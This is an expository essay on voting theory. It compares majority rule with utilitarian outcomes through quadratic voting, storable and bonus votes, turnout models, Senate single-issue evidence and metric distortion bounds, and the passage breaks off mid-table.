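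Groups can also gain by cooperating. In a group of ten people with equal stakes, each member who takes the others' gains into account buys ten times as many votes as they would alone. If A's 60 supporters and B's 40 both do this, and p stays the same for everyone, their votes are in the ratio 60 × 60 × 1 to 40 × 40 × 2, or 3,600 to 3,200. A, the lukewarm majority's choice, could therefore win again if both parties were well disciplined.

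Weyl argues that small conspiracies are less dangerous than they look. He calculates that in a state the size of California, three to seven extreme voters could do serious harm if nobody expected them and they all bought as many votes as they had promised. But each conspirator is tempted to buy fewer, so the group might need nearly a hundred members. If other voters expected a conspiracy, they would buy more votes themselves, and it might take about a thousand conspirators to do much damage. Political parties are far larger than that and can organize openly.

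Because the price rises with each extra vote, a voter can save money by using false identities. Ten votes cost one person $100, but only $10 if he poses as ten people. Weyl estimates that one extreme voter with one or two dozen identities could distort a vote in California if nobody suspected the fraud, but would need hundreds of thousands of identities if everybody suspected it. A public election that checks its electoral roll could probably catch most false identities, while an online poll might not.

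### Is it fair to sell influence?

Willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as how much someone cares. Suppose B's 40 supporters are richer, so a dollar adds half as much to their well-being as it does for A's supporters. Their $200 stakes then represent the same gain in well-being as the A supporters' $100 stakes. A is now the utilitarian winner by 60 to 40, but quadratic voting still elects B.

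The distortion can cancel out if both sides have the same mix of rich and poor people with the same range of feelings, because richer voters' extra purchases then help both sides in proportion. It does the most harm when rich and poor want opposite things, as they may on taxes or public housing. Officials could charge poorer people less, but they would have to decide how much a dollar is worth to people at each level of wealth, which is a political question.

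Some people would object to selling votes even if it always elected the utilitarian winner. Many democrats think that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence a decision, whether or not they all use it. If everyone had the same wealth, quadratic voting could meet this standard, because a person who bought few votes could have bought more for the same sacrifice as anyone else. With unequal wealth it can't, because paying for the same votes might mean giving up a luxury for one person and a meal for another. Eguia and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that economic power should not bring political power.

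Defenders can reply that the rich already buy influence through donations and lobbying, and that the rising price of each extra vote limits what a fortune can do, since a million dollars buys only a thousand votes. This would be a strong reply if quadratic voting replaced lobbying, but the two might exist side by side. Quadratic voting would also give the rich an advantage in the voting rules themselves, which majority rule does not.

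Eric Posner, a law professor, and Weyl proposed the method for politics in *Voting Squared*, where they disclosed that they had co-founded a company to commercialise it. Supporters of the method have since turned to an artificial currency. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos tried in 2017 to remove the influence of wealth by giving everybody the same number of credits to divide among several elections. The number of credits a voter uses in an election is still the square of the number of votes cast, and using more there leaves the voter with less influence over the others.

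### A stock of votes for several decisions

The economist Alessandra Casella had already developed a simpler method called storable votes. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) describes a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed stock of votes and may cast any number of them on any decision. In the laboratory experiments, people cast more votes when they cared more. They did not follow the best strategy exactly, but the group's total benefit was close to what the theory predicted.

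Suppose 60 voters oppose 40 others on three decisions, and each voter has three votes to divide among them. If everyone in the majority casts one vote on each decision, the minority can put all its votes on one and win it by 120 to 60. But if the majority also cares most about that decision, it can put all its votes there too and win by 180 to 120. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that the minority wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little.

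*A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) adapts the idea to large electorates. Everyone gets one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them. If stakes follow the same pattern on every proposal, each voter does best to use the bonus on the proposal they care about most. They gain influence on that proposal and lose a little on the others, because other people's bonus votes make those results less predictable.

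The gain depends on how much more people care about their top issue than about the average one. Suppose there are four proposals and each voter's stake in each one is a random number between 0 and 1. The average stake is 0.5, and a voter's highest stake averages 0.8. If nobody knows in advance which way opinion leans, and the bonus counts the same as an ordinary vote, voters' gain over deciding by coin toss is 12% larger than under majority voting.

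In this example, neither side tends to care more than the other, and the gain per person becomes tiny in a large electorate. The gain persists when opinion is evenly divided and one side has more people with strong feelings, which is where majority voting is most likely to go wrong. The bonus vote could be useful if such cases are common. Casella and Gelman cite a study of more than 800 California ballot measures between 1912 and 1989, which found that electorates were typically evenly split.

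Each additional storable vote on a decision uses up just one of a voter's stored votes, so in a large electorate everyone with several bonus votes should put them all on one decision. Quadratic credits reward spreading votes out, because casting n votes on a decision uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one decision or five on each of four, for a total of 20.

### Four California initiatives

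Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both methods on real proposals. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four initiatives that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The initiatives concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Each person also divided 100 points among the four initiatives according to how important each one was.

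The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the two methods. After removing careless or incomplete answers, they had 306 people with one bonus vote each and 313 using a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2, so people who concentrated their votes had less total weight. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation that supported any proposal that passed.

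Neither method changed any result. The minority came closest to winning on immigration, where the quadratic vote was 124.6 to 124.4 against the proposal. But each sample gave only one result per proposal, so Casella and Sanchez created 10,000 simulated electorates from each sample by drawing people at random, sometimes drawing the same person more than once.

They measured welfare by adding up the points of the people on the winning side of each proposal. On their scale, 0% is the average result of deciding by coin toss and 100% means the side with more points always wins. They tried different assumptions about how people use their votes, from repeating their actual choices to following the best strategy. The table averages over these assumptions except in the last row.

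| | Bonus vote | Simplified quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates where a minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Where a minority won, how often total welfare fell | 11% | 31% |
| The same, using people's actual choices | 28% | 36% |

Average welfare was higher under both the bonus vote and quadratic voting than under majority voting, but the differences were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. With people's actual choices, total welfare fell in more than a quarter of the electorates where a minority won something under the bonus vote, and in more than a third under quadratic voting.

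The two columns aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because majority voting happened to do much better in the second group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated how people would vote, minorities won something in 34% of electorates under quadratic voting and 18% under the bonus vote. Welfare fell in about the same share of those cases, 13% and 14%.

People didn't use the quadratic options as the theory recommends. About 40% chose the single heavy vote, although only 24% should have done so given the points they had assigned. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better in their data if everybody also cast an ordinary vote on each proposal.

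The points are also a limited measure of welfare. No one was rewarded for reporting them truthfully, and because everyone had exactly 100, they show only each person's priorities among the four proposals.

### The trouble with a single race

If voters in a two-candidate mayoral election have nothing else to spend their credits on, they all spend every credit. With 100 credits each, every voter casts ten votes, and A wins 600 to 400. Storable votes give the same result.

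Putting the mayoral race on the same ballot as other decisions would give the credits another use. Suppose there is also a referendum on housing, and the chance of changing the result is the same in both. A voter with 100 credits does best to use them all, casting votes in proportion to their stakes. If A's 60 supporters each have a stake of 3 in the mayoral race and 4 in the referendum, each casts six votes for A and eight on housing. B's 40 supporters each have a stake of 6 in the mayoral race, twice that of A's supporters.

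| B supporters' stake in the referendum | Their votes for B | Result | Total stakes in the mayoral race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 each | B wins, 400 to 360 | 240 for B, 180 for A |
| 8 | 6 each | A wins, 360 to 240 | 240 for B, 180 for A |

In the second row, B's supporters care twice as much as A's about both decisions, but their votes don't show it because every voter has the same budget. Who becomes mayor therefore depends on what else is on the ballot. A's campaign would have a reason to propose a referendum that B's supporters couldn't ignore, hoping they would use up their credits on it. Casella and Gelman see the comparison with other decisions as necessary, since a single referendum gives no basis for saying one side cares more than the other.

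Letting voters save credits for future elections would help a little. Lalley and Weyl assume there are enough small decisions for a saved credit to keep a steady value. But a mayoral election is one of a city's largest decisions, and people who expect to move away would have no reason to save credits.

Budgets of voting credits suit groups that have many things to decide at once. In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a quadratic system of credits to set priorities for $40 million among proposals that would have cost $120 million. Legislators who spent many of their credits on one proposal had less influence over the rest.

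## Does an ordinary election already register strength of feeling?

Quadratic voting makes people pay for extra votes, but even an ordinary vote takes time and effort to cast, so people who hardly care who wins may not bother. B's 40 supporters could therefore win a majority vote against A's 60 if their turnout rate were more than one and a half times as high. B is the utilitarian winner if its supporters care, on average, more than one and a half times as much as A's. If each side's turnout rate were exactly proportional to how much its supporters cared on average, majority voting would therefore elect the utilitarian winner.

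### Turnout in proportion to stakes

Economists often assume that people vote when the cost of voting is less than their stake multiplied by the chance that their vote changes the result. Suppose again that A's supporters each have a stake of $100 and B's have $200. If a vote has a 10% chance of changing the result, which is realistic when very few people vote, A's supporters will vote if it costs them less than $10, and B's if it costs less than $20. If costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, 10% of A's supporters and 20% of B's vote, so B wins by 8 votes to 6.

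Ledyard's *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections* (1984) launched this line of work. In its model, the candidates also choose their policies, and both may settle on the one the electorate prefers once strength of feeling counts. Nobody then has a reason to vote, because the candidates offer the same policy.

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, apply the argument to candidates with fixed positions. They show that when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, B wins a large election in which 51% of voters slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B. Even a 10% minority wins if its members care more than nine times as much as the other 90%.

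A vote for the trailing candidate is more likely to change the result than a vote for the leader, because the trailing candidate is more likely to be exactly one vote behind than one vote ahead. The proof has to account for this difference. In the 60–40 election, the difference gives A's supporters an extra reason to vote, which lowers B's expected share of the votes from 57% to about 55%.

It can't put A ahead, however. When costs range evenly from zero, the ratio of B's expected votes to A's equals the ratio of their total stakes multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' chances of casting a deciding vote. B's supporters have the larger total stake. If A were ahead, they would also have the better chance of casting a deciding vote, so B would have more expected votes than A, which is a contradiction.

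In a large electorate, this result doesn't require voting costs to be spread evenly. One vote is so unlikely to matter that only people with costs close to zero vote, and within such a narrow range almost any smooth distribution of costs is nearly even. As the electorate grows, the turnout rate falls towards zero, but the number of voters keeps rising and B's lead becomes too large for chance to reverse. With only 14 voters, as in the example, A would still win quite often by chance.

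The result depends on its assumptions. The 2012 version assumes that voting costs are unrelated to which side people support or how much they care, and that some people can vote at almost no cost. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) let stakes, costs and electorate size all vary at random. They identify conditions under which a large majority-rule election is certain to pick the utilitarian winner, and show that it can pick the wrong candidate when those conditions fail. A small group can decide a large election if it contains most of the people who find voting worthwhile, whether because they care more or because voting costs them less. Campbell (1999) examines this kind of influence in *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities*.

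Krishna and Morgan also prove that simple majority is the only threshold with this property when nobody knows in advance how support divides. Faravelli and Man (2020), in *Generalized majority rules*, find that if people do know, a range of thresholds does equally well. They also show that in this case, once the population is large enough, every voting rule does worse than choosing the side with more expected support without a vote, because an election takes voters some effort and gives the same answer.

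### Why people vote when their vote won't matter

Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, collect estimates of how often one vote decides an election. The chance was about 1 in 60 million in the 2008 US presidential election, and about 1 in 10 million even in the few states where a vote mattered most. For the US House of Representatives, it is roughly 1 in 89,000. Someone with a $10,000 stake in a House race would therefore gain about 11 cents on average by voting, less than a bus fare to the polls.

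Most people who vote must have some other reason, such as a sense of duty or the satisfaction of supporting their side. Even a weak reason of this kind affects turnout far more than the calculation does. Suppose a city of 100,000 voters is divided 60–40 between A and B, and half of each camp votes out of duty. A then gets 30,000 votes and B gets 20,000. The calculation might bring out a few dozen more people, mostly for B, which is too few to change the result.

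Voters also respond only weakly to their chance of casting the deciding vote. In 2008 that chance varied between states by a factor of more than a hundred, but turnout varied far less. Thomas Schwartz, who objected to counting intensity on moral grounds, suggested that even a close race raises that chance only negligibly.

Kaplow and Kominers therefore study the opposite case, in which people ignore their chance of deciding the result and vote whenever the benefits of taking part outweigh the burdens. If those benefits and burdens are unrelated to which candidate people prefer, voters are a representative sample of the public, and A wins 60–40 whether turnout is 20% or 80%, but if they are related, any result is possible.

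Strength of feeling can still matter if people who care more get more satisfaction from voting. Suppose A's 60 supporters each value the act of voting at $5, B's 40 supporters each value it at $10, and the cost of voting is spread evenly from nothing to $20 within each group. Then 15 of A's supporters and 20 of B's vote, so B wins. If everyone also feels a duty to vote worth another $5, each side gets 30 votes. If the sense of duty is any stronger, A wins.

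Some theorists defend the original calculation. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt, 2015) finds that many people can have good reason to vote if nobody is sure how popular the candidates are. In this model, too, the apparent underdog's supporters turn out at a higher rate, which partly offsets the leader's advantage. *Altruism and Voting* assumes that people care about everyone's welfare, so the benefit they see in voting grows with the electorate. If electing the better mayor would be worth $20 to each of 500,000 residents, a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing that about is worth $100 to such a voter.

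Altruism could explain high turnout, but it makes turnout a poorer guide to personal stakes. An altruist votes because she thinks her candidate would be good for the city, and A's lukewarm supporters may believe this of A as firmly as B's supporters believe it of B.

### Voting costs some people more than others

Turnout also depends on who can spare the time. A retired homeowner can vote at any hour, while a tenant with two jobs may lose pay by going. In the first example, 8 of B's supporters and 6 of A's voted. If voting cost B's supporters up to $200 each instead of up to $100, only 4 of them would vote, and A would win. Buying votes at a quadratic price causes a similar distortion, because rich people can afford more votes.

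Parties and social groups also put pressure on their members to vote. In *Voter Participation with Collusive Parties*, Levine and Mattozzi (2016) model two parties whose members punish one another for not voting. If enforcement is easy and both parties have the same amount to gain, the larger one has the advantage. If enforcement is difficult, the smaller one may have the advantage. A small, well-organised group can therefore outvote a larger one without caring more about the result.

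Governments can remove the effect of turnout by making everybody vote, as Australia tries to do. Krishna and Morgan show that majority rule is no longer utilitarian if penalties for not voting are high enough to bring everyone to the polls. In the 60–40 election, all 100 people would then vote and A would win. High voluntary turnout has a similar effect. If more than two-thirds of A's supporters vote, A wins even if all 40 of B's supporters vote too.

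So the turnout argument makes an awkward case against compulsory voting, which would bring in people who stay away because they don't care, but would also protect those who stay away because they don't have the time.

### Liquor referendums in Texas

Some Texas communities ban the sale of alcohol, and residents can petition for a referendum to relax the ban. In *Voter Turnout*, Coate and Conlin (2002) studied 363 of these referendums, held between 1976 and 1996 in communities where all retail sales of alcohol were illegal. The communities were small, averaging 4,415 people of voting age. The referendums suit the question well because they were usually held on a different day from other elections, so people had no other reason to go to the polls.

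Turnout averaged 36% but ranged from less than 10% to more than 75%. On average, 17% of the voting-age population voted to relax the ban and 19% voted to keep it. The ban survived in 213 places, although support for relaxing it averaged 55% in Coate and Conlin's model. These averages suggest that about 31% of people who wanted to relax the ban voted, compared with 42% of those who wanted to keep it.

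In the model, people do their part for their side by following the rule about when to vote that would be best for its members as a whole, given what the other side does. Under a stricter rule, members vote even when it is inconvenient, which makes winning more likely but puts a greater burden on them. A side's turnout therefore rises with the square root of its stake, so people who care four times as much are only twice as likely to vote.

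Under this formula, turnout reflects intensity but understates it. B's supporters, who care twice as much, would vote at 1.41 times the rate of A's supporters, short of the 1.5 times they need. They would have to care more than 2.25 times as much to win. For the rough Texas averages, the formula implies that people who wanted to keep the ban cared nearly twice as much as those who wanted to relax it.

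This is some evidence that a more passionate minority can win a real vote, but the 55% is an estimate from the model, not a count of opinions. The model also assumes that voting is equally easy for both sides, so it attributes the gap in turnout to feeling alone. But Coate and Conlin estimate that Baptists and people over 50 were more likely to oppose alcohol sales, and those voters may also have had more free time, or a church to remind them to vote.

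The model fits the data better than models in which turnout depends only on how strongly people feel or only on how popular they think their side is. Coate and Conlin (2004) report in the published version that it also outperforms a simple model of expressive voting, in which people vote for the satisfaction of voting.

The same referendums are evidence against the idea that people decide whether to vote by calculating their chance of deciding the result. Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, found that a model built on this idea predicts turnout fairly well but predicts closer results than occurred. In such a model, people must expect a close race, even when one side is much larger or cares much more, because otherwise few of them would vote. The average gap between the two sides in Texas was 25% of the votes cast. In a community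 of average size and turnout, that is about 400 votes out of 1,600, so no single vote was close to deciding the result.

### Voters who care about one issue

People who feel strongly about one issue can also influence an election by voting on that issue alone. Imagine that 90 of 100 voters favour stricter gun laws but choose their candidate on other grounds, and divide 45–45. The remaining 10 oppose stricter gun laws and vote on nothing else. If only one candidate sides with the 10, that candidate wins by 55 to 45. Both candidates therefore have a reason to side with the 10, and the 90 don't get the laws they want. The strategy stops working if a small part of the majority cares enough about guns to switch candidates. If 5 of the winning candidate's other 45 supporters switched, the race would be tied, and if 6 did, that candidate would lose.

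*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a similar case. After a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that 90% of Americans wanted more background checks on gun buyers. In the US Senate the following April, 54 of the 100 senators voted for a measure to expand the checks, but it needed 60 votes to go forward, so minority passion was not the only cause of its failure.

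To separate voters' influence from senators' own opinions, Bouton and colleagues use the Senate's staggered elections. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so on any given bill some are about to face the voters while others have years to wait. If a passionate minority influences senators, those who personally disagree with it should move towards it as their own election approaches, while those who already agree should not change.

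They compare votes on three issues that few people rank as the country's most important problem. In 2017 surveys, fewer than 3% of Americans named the environment, fewer than 2% gun control and fewer than 0.5% abortion.

| Issue | Passionate minorities | Effect of an approaching election |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Mostly opponents of gun control | Democrats become more likely to vote for gun rights |
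| Environment | Mostly supporters of regulation | Republicans become more likely to vote for regulation |
| Abortion | Similar numbers on both sides | No change in either party |

The changes appeared only where the theory predicts them. Senators who were retiring or held safe seats didn't change, and neither did those from states where the passionate minority was very small or very large. Bouton and colleagues also consider whether money could be the cause, but lobbying spending on gun regulation was only about 2% of spending on finance and insurance.

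This is stronger evidence than the Texas data that intensity influences politicians, because the same senators change their votes when their incentives change. It doesn't show that total welfare rises. The 10 voters in the example win because guns matter more to them than anything else on the ballot, but people in the majority may care just as much about guns and even more about their jobs.

### Showing candidates that you care

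Candidates can't court an intense minority unless they can recognise one, and every voter has a reason to claim to feel strongly. Hill (2022) argues in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that people prove they feel strongly by doing things that take time or money, such as attending rallies, volunteering and donating.

Hill's model has three voters and two candidates who want only votes. Two voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the opposite. Each voter cares either a little, worth 1 in his example, or a lot, worth 6. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how much they care. Voters may first take a costly action, then the candidates choose their policies, and finally everyone votes. Other considerations also affect votes, so nobody's vote is certain, but the more a voter cares about the policy, the more likely it is to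 decide their vote. Candidates therefore gain by siding with the minority voter when that voter cares more than the other two combined.

Suppose each voter has a 25% chance of caring a lot, and the action costs 0.5625. The third voter gets the policy he wants only if he acts and neither of the others does, which has a 56.25% chance. If he cares a lot, the policy is worth 6 to him, so acting gains him 0.5625 × 6 − 0.5625, or about 2.8. If he cares a little, it is worth 1, so acting gains him nothing. Candidates can therefore tell the two kinds of voter apart by whether they act. Voters in the majority who care a lot also act, because doing so guarantees their policy and leaves them with about 5.4, compared with less than 5 if they do nothing.

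Signaling uses up effort, and the majority sometimes loses. Hill finds that allowing such action raises total welfare only if people who care a lot care more than five times as much as people who care a little. At a ratio of two to one, as with B's supporters, it would do more harm than good in his three-voter electorate. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, which charges voters for the loss they cause others, would always pick the policy with the higher total. But Hill calculates that, after the payments, voters would be worse off on average than under ordinary electoral competition.

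Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) extends the argument to larger groups. Candidates may side with an intense minority whatever the ratio of minority to majority, but only if the minority's size and intensity together are large enough. In a large electorate, however, each member of the minority would rather leave the volunteering to others. To make the model work there, Hill assumes that candidates treat a group as intense only if all its members act, a much stricter test than any campaign uses. Actions such as volunteering and donating also have the same weakness as turnout, because a large donation may reflect wealth instead of strong feeling.

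### Counting intensity twice

If strong feelings already bring more of B's supporters to the polls, a ballot that also records feelings can count them twice. Suppose A has 60 supporters and B's supporters care twice as much about the result. B is then the utilitarian winner with at least 31 supporters. Suppose also that voters honestly score A and B with a gap proportional to how much they care, so each B supporter who votes moves the totals twice as far as each A supporter. The table shows how many supporters B needs to win.

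| Who votes | Majority vote | Honest score voting |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 61 | 31 |
| Turnout rises with the square root of the stake | 43 | 22 |
| Turnout rises in proportion to the stake | 31 | 16 |

When everybody votes, honest score voting sets the right threshold for a minority win, and majority voting sets it much too high. When turnout is proportional to stakes, majority voting sets the right threshold, and under score voting 16 people with a total stake of 32 can defeat 60 people with a total stake of 60. In the middle row, which follows Coate and Conlin's formula, score voting sets the threshold too low and majority voting sets it too high, by about the same number of people.

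The problem would be worse if people considered their chance of changing the result when deciding whether to vote. A ballot that moves the totals twice as far is about twice as likely to change the winner, so B's supporters would have twice the stake and twice the chance, and would be four times as likely to vote. Eight B supporters would then be enough to defeat A's 60.

Krishna and Morgan find the same compounding under a two-thirds rule, where A needs twice as many votes as B. With voluntary turnout, the rule gives B's supporters four times the weight of A's, rather than twice the weight. When the race is close to the threshold, a vote for B is about twice as likely to matter as a vote for A. If the other voters split 19 to 9 for A, for example, one more vote for B turns A's victory into a defeat, while a single vote for A can only make or break a tie. This gives B's supporters more reason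 to vote, so they benefit from both the rule and their higher turnout.

If every voter exaggerated by giving one candidate the highest score and the other the lowest, a two-candidate score vote would become a majority vote. Only turnout would then register how much people cared, so strength of feeling would no longer be counted twice.

Candidates who court an intense minority don't cause the same double counting. If A has adopted the policy that B's supporters care about most, those supporters lose less if A wins, so their honest scores for the two candidates will be closer together. The double counting comes from turnout, so it should be smallest where nearly everybody votes and largest in elections like the Texas referendums, where about a third of people vote.

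## How often do the two principles pick different winners, and how much is lost?

In the invented 60–40 election, the majority's candidate and the utilitarian winner differ. How often they differ in other elections depends on how strength of feeling varies among voters, and how much society loses when they do depends on how much more the minority can care than the majority.

### When the mean and the median agree

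*Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) compares candidates A and B using each voter's utility gap, which is the utility of A minus the utility of B. A majority prefers A if the median gap is above zero, and A has the larger total utility if the mean gap is above zero. In the 60–40 election, 60 of the gaps are 1 and 40 are −2, so the median is 1 but the mean is −0.2. Majority rule and utilitarian choice agree whenever the mean and the median have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of candidates, there is a Condorcet winner, who is also the utilitarian winner.

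The mean and median of any set of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation. A majority can therefore reject the better candidate only when that candidate's average advantage is no larger than the standard deviation of voters' preferences. In the 60–40 election, the standard deviation is about 1.5, seven times the mean.

The two principles also tend to agree when strength of feeling is unrelated to which side a voter is on. Suppose A's and B's supporters care equally on average, but individuals differ so much that the standard deviation is as large as the average. If 100 voters split 60–40, the minority's total strength of feeling exceeds the majority's only about 2% of the time. The chance is the same when 10,000 voters split 51–49, and practically zero when a million voters do.

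Pivato proves a more general result for voters whose utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. If, for every pair of candidates, the mean and median utility gaps have the same sign, the chance that the Condorcet winner is also the utilitarian winner approaches 100% as the electorate grows. In an illustrative calculation with seven candidates and 10,000 voters, that chance is at least 97.5%. Bell-shaped distributions meet the condition unless two candidates have exactly the same average utility.

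He also considers spatial models, in which voters and candidates are points in a space of policies and voters prefer candidates closer to them. If voters' positions follow a bell curve and their utility falls with the square of the distance, the gap in utility between two candidates changes at a steady rate with a voter's position. The gaps therefore follow a bell curve too, and their mean and median are almost equal. The candidate closest to the centre is likely to be both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, similarly concludes that the Borda count and approval voting often find the best or nearly the best candidate in a large population with enough statistical regularity.

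These theorems are less reassuring than they seem, because their condition on the distribution nearly assumes the conclusion. If 60% of the people in the distribution gain 1 from A and 40% gain 2 from B, a larger electorate makes the two principles more likely to disagree. Bell curves are symmetrical, but a lukewarm majority and a passionate minority make a lopsided distribution, as when a new road slightly helps a whole city and ruins one street. The theorems also leave out turnout, which can make the two principles agree for a different reason.

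An older result, from Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor in 1969, has the same limitation. They assumed that each voter values each of two options at either 0 or 1, so everyone who has a preference cares equally. They showed that simple majority then gives the highest expected total value of any rule that treats voters alike. When Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim let some voters care more than others in ways that a designer can predict, they found that the best rule that rewards honest voting gives those voters more votes.

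### What a vote count shows about welfare

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* makes no assumption about how feelings are distributed. In it, the economist Charles Manski imagines people who live under policy A and vote on whether to replace it with policy B. Officials know people's utilities under A, on a common scale from 0 to 1, and everyone votes honestly.

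Suppose everyone's utility under A is 0.5, and 60% vote for B. Those 60% expect a utility between 0.5 and 1 under B, and the other 40% expect one between 0 and 0.5. The average under B could therefore be as low as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 or as high as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Since 0.5 lies within this range, we can't tell from the vote which policy is better. Even if 99% voted for B, the range would be 0.495 to 0.995, which still includes 0.5. Manski proves that the range always includes the average under A, whatever the vote.

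Officials still have to choose, and one cautious approach, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose largest possible loss is smaller. The table applies it to three cases in which everyone has the same utility under A.

| Average under A | Vote for B | Possible average under B | Most that keeping A could lose | Most that adopting B could lose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
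| 0.7 | 60% | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.28 | A |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 to 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.18 | B |

Manski shows that this approach adopts B whenever B's share of the vote is larger than the average utility under A. People who are already doing well have little to gain from a change and a lot to lose, so a good status quo should be harder to replace and a bad one easier, even for a minority. Neither majority rule nor a two-thirds requirement depends on how good the status quo is. An official who looked only at the worst possible outcome would never adopt B, because the lowest possible average utility under B is always below the average under A.

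This threshold would be hard to use in an election because officials would have to measure people's well-being on a common scale. It also requires a status quo, which a contest between two newcomers doesn't have. A vote on whether to keep a sitting mayor comes close to having one.

### How bad can the loss be?

Computer scientists measure the largest possible loss as a voting method's distortion, which is the highest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. If voters' utilities can be any size, this ratio has no limit. For example, if each of A's 60 supporters gains 1 from A's victory and each of B's 40 supporters gains 1,500 from B's, majority rule elects A, although B's total is a thousand times as large.

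One way to limit the loss is to make each voter's utilities add up to 1. With two candidates, everybody who prefers A then values A at 0.5 or more. If they are a majority, A gets at least a quarter of the available total and B gets at most three-quarters, so B's total is at most three times A's. The guarantee gets worse with more candidates. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* that the best ratio any method can guarantee from rankings alone grows with the square of the number of candidates.

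To see how the loss can grow so fast, suppose each of ten candidates is the favourite of about a tenth of the voters, and A wins a plurality vote by a handful of ballots. A's supporters might be nearly indifferent, valuing all ten candidates at about 0.1, while nobody else values A at all. C's supporters might value C at 1 and the others at 0, and supporters of the other eight candidates might value C at about 0.5, almost as highly as their own favourite. C's total would then be about fifty times A's.

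The other way to limit the loss is to assume a spatial model, in which each voter's dissatisfaction equals their distance from the winner. Suppose A and B are 2 miles apart. Of 100 voters, 51 stand just on A's side of the midpoint and 49 stand at B.

| Voters | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 near the midpoint | 1 | 1 |
| 49 at B | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 51 |

A wins by 51 to 49, but the total distance is nearly three times what it would be if B won. The ratio gets closer to 3 as the split gets closer to even.

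If a majority prefers A to B, the voters' total distance from A is at most 3 times their total distance from B. Everyone who prefers A is at least half the distance between the candidates away from B, so the total distance from B is substantial too. Electing A instead of B makes each of B's supporters worse off by at most the full distance between the candidates, and makes nobody else worse off. If a share p of the voters prefers A, the ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − p)/p, which is 3 for an even split, 2.33 for 60–40 and 1.22 for 90–10.

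The 60–40 election fits this model if A's supporters stand half a mile from A and a mile and a half from B, and B's supporters stand at B. The total distance is 110 miles if A wins and 90 if B wins, so electing A, as majority rule does, makes the total 22% higher.

But the spatial assumption excludes many of the cases that trouble critics of majority rule. If a voter is close to both candidates, the candidates must be close to each other, so no voter can strongly prefer one to the other. A majority that would be happy with either candidate therefore can't exist alongside a minority that can't bear one of them. The pizza example doesn't fit the assumption, because two friends like both toppings a lot and the third can't eat one of them. The limit of 3 applies when the majority is lukewarm because both candidates are far from what it wants.

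### The best guarantees from rankings

No method that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3, even with two voters. If one prefers A and the other prefers B, the method has to elect one of the two candidates, say A. The ballots would be the same if A and B were 2 miles apart, with A's supporter midway between them and B's supporter at B. The voters' total distance to A would then be 3 miles, compared with 1 mile to B.

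Researchers did not find a method that guarantees 3 with several candidates until 2020. A later method, Plurality Veto, is simple enough to use by hand. Candidates start with one point for each first choice. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate left with points wins. In Smith's electorate, this elects X, the favourite of the 51. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that electing the Condorcet winner, when there is one, also guarantees 3. So on this measure, a majority's favourite is as safe a choice as rankings allow.

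Lotteries can do better on average. In the two-voter example, tossing a coin gives an average of 2 miles, halfway between 1 and 3. Cai and colleagues found a lottery that guarantees an average ratio of at most 2.1248 with any number of candidates, and no lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2.11264. Very roughly, they choose the probabilities so that voters would seldom prefer another candidate to one drawn from the lottery.

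Their lottery may give many candidates a chance. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery between two candidates can always beat 3, though in general only by a minute amount. No such lottery can guarantee better than 7/3 (about 2.33), which is achievable whenever one candidate is the favourite of half the voters. These figures are averages over the lottery's possible outcomes, but a city holds each election only once, and voters who lose by chance won't care much that the lottery was well designed.

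### What a little information about passion adds

*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) examines how much the guarantee improves if each voter also reveals whether their preference is stronger than a chosen threshold. Strength is a ratio, so someone 1 mile from A and 3 miles from B prefers A by a factor of 3. The table uses the paper's formula for two candidates.

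| A preference counts as strong if the favourite is closer by a factor of at least | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
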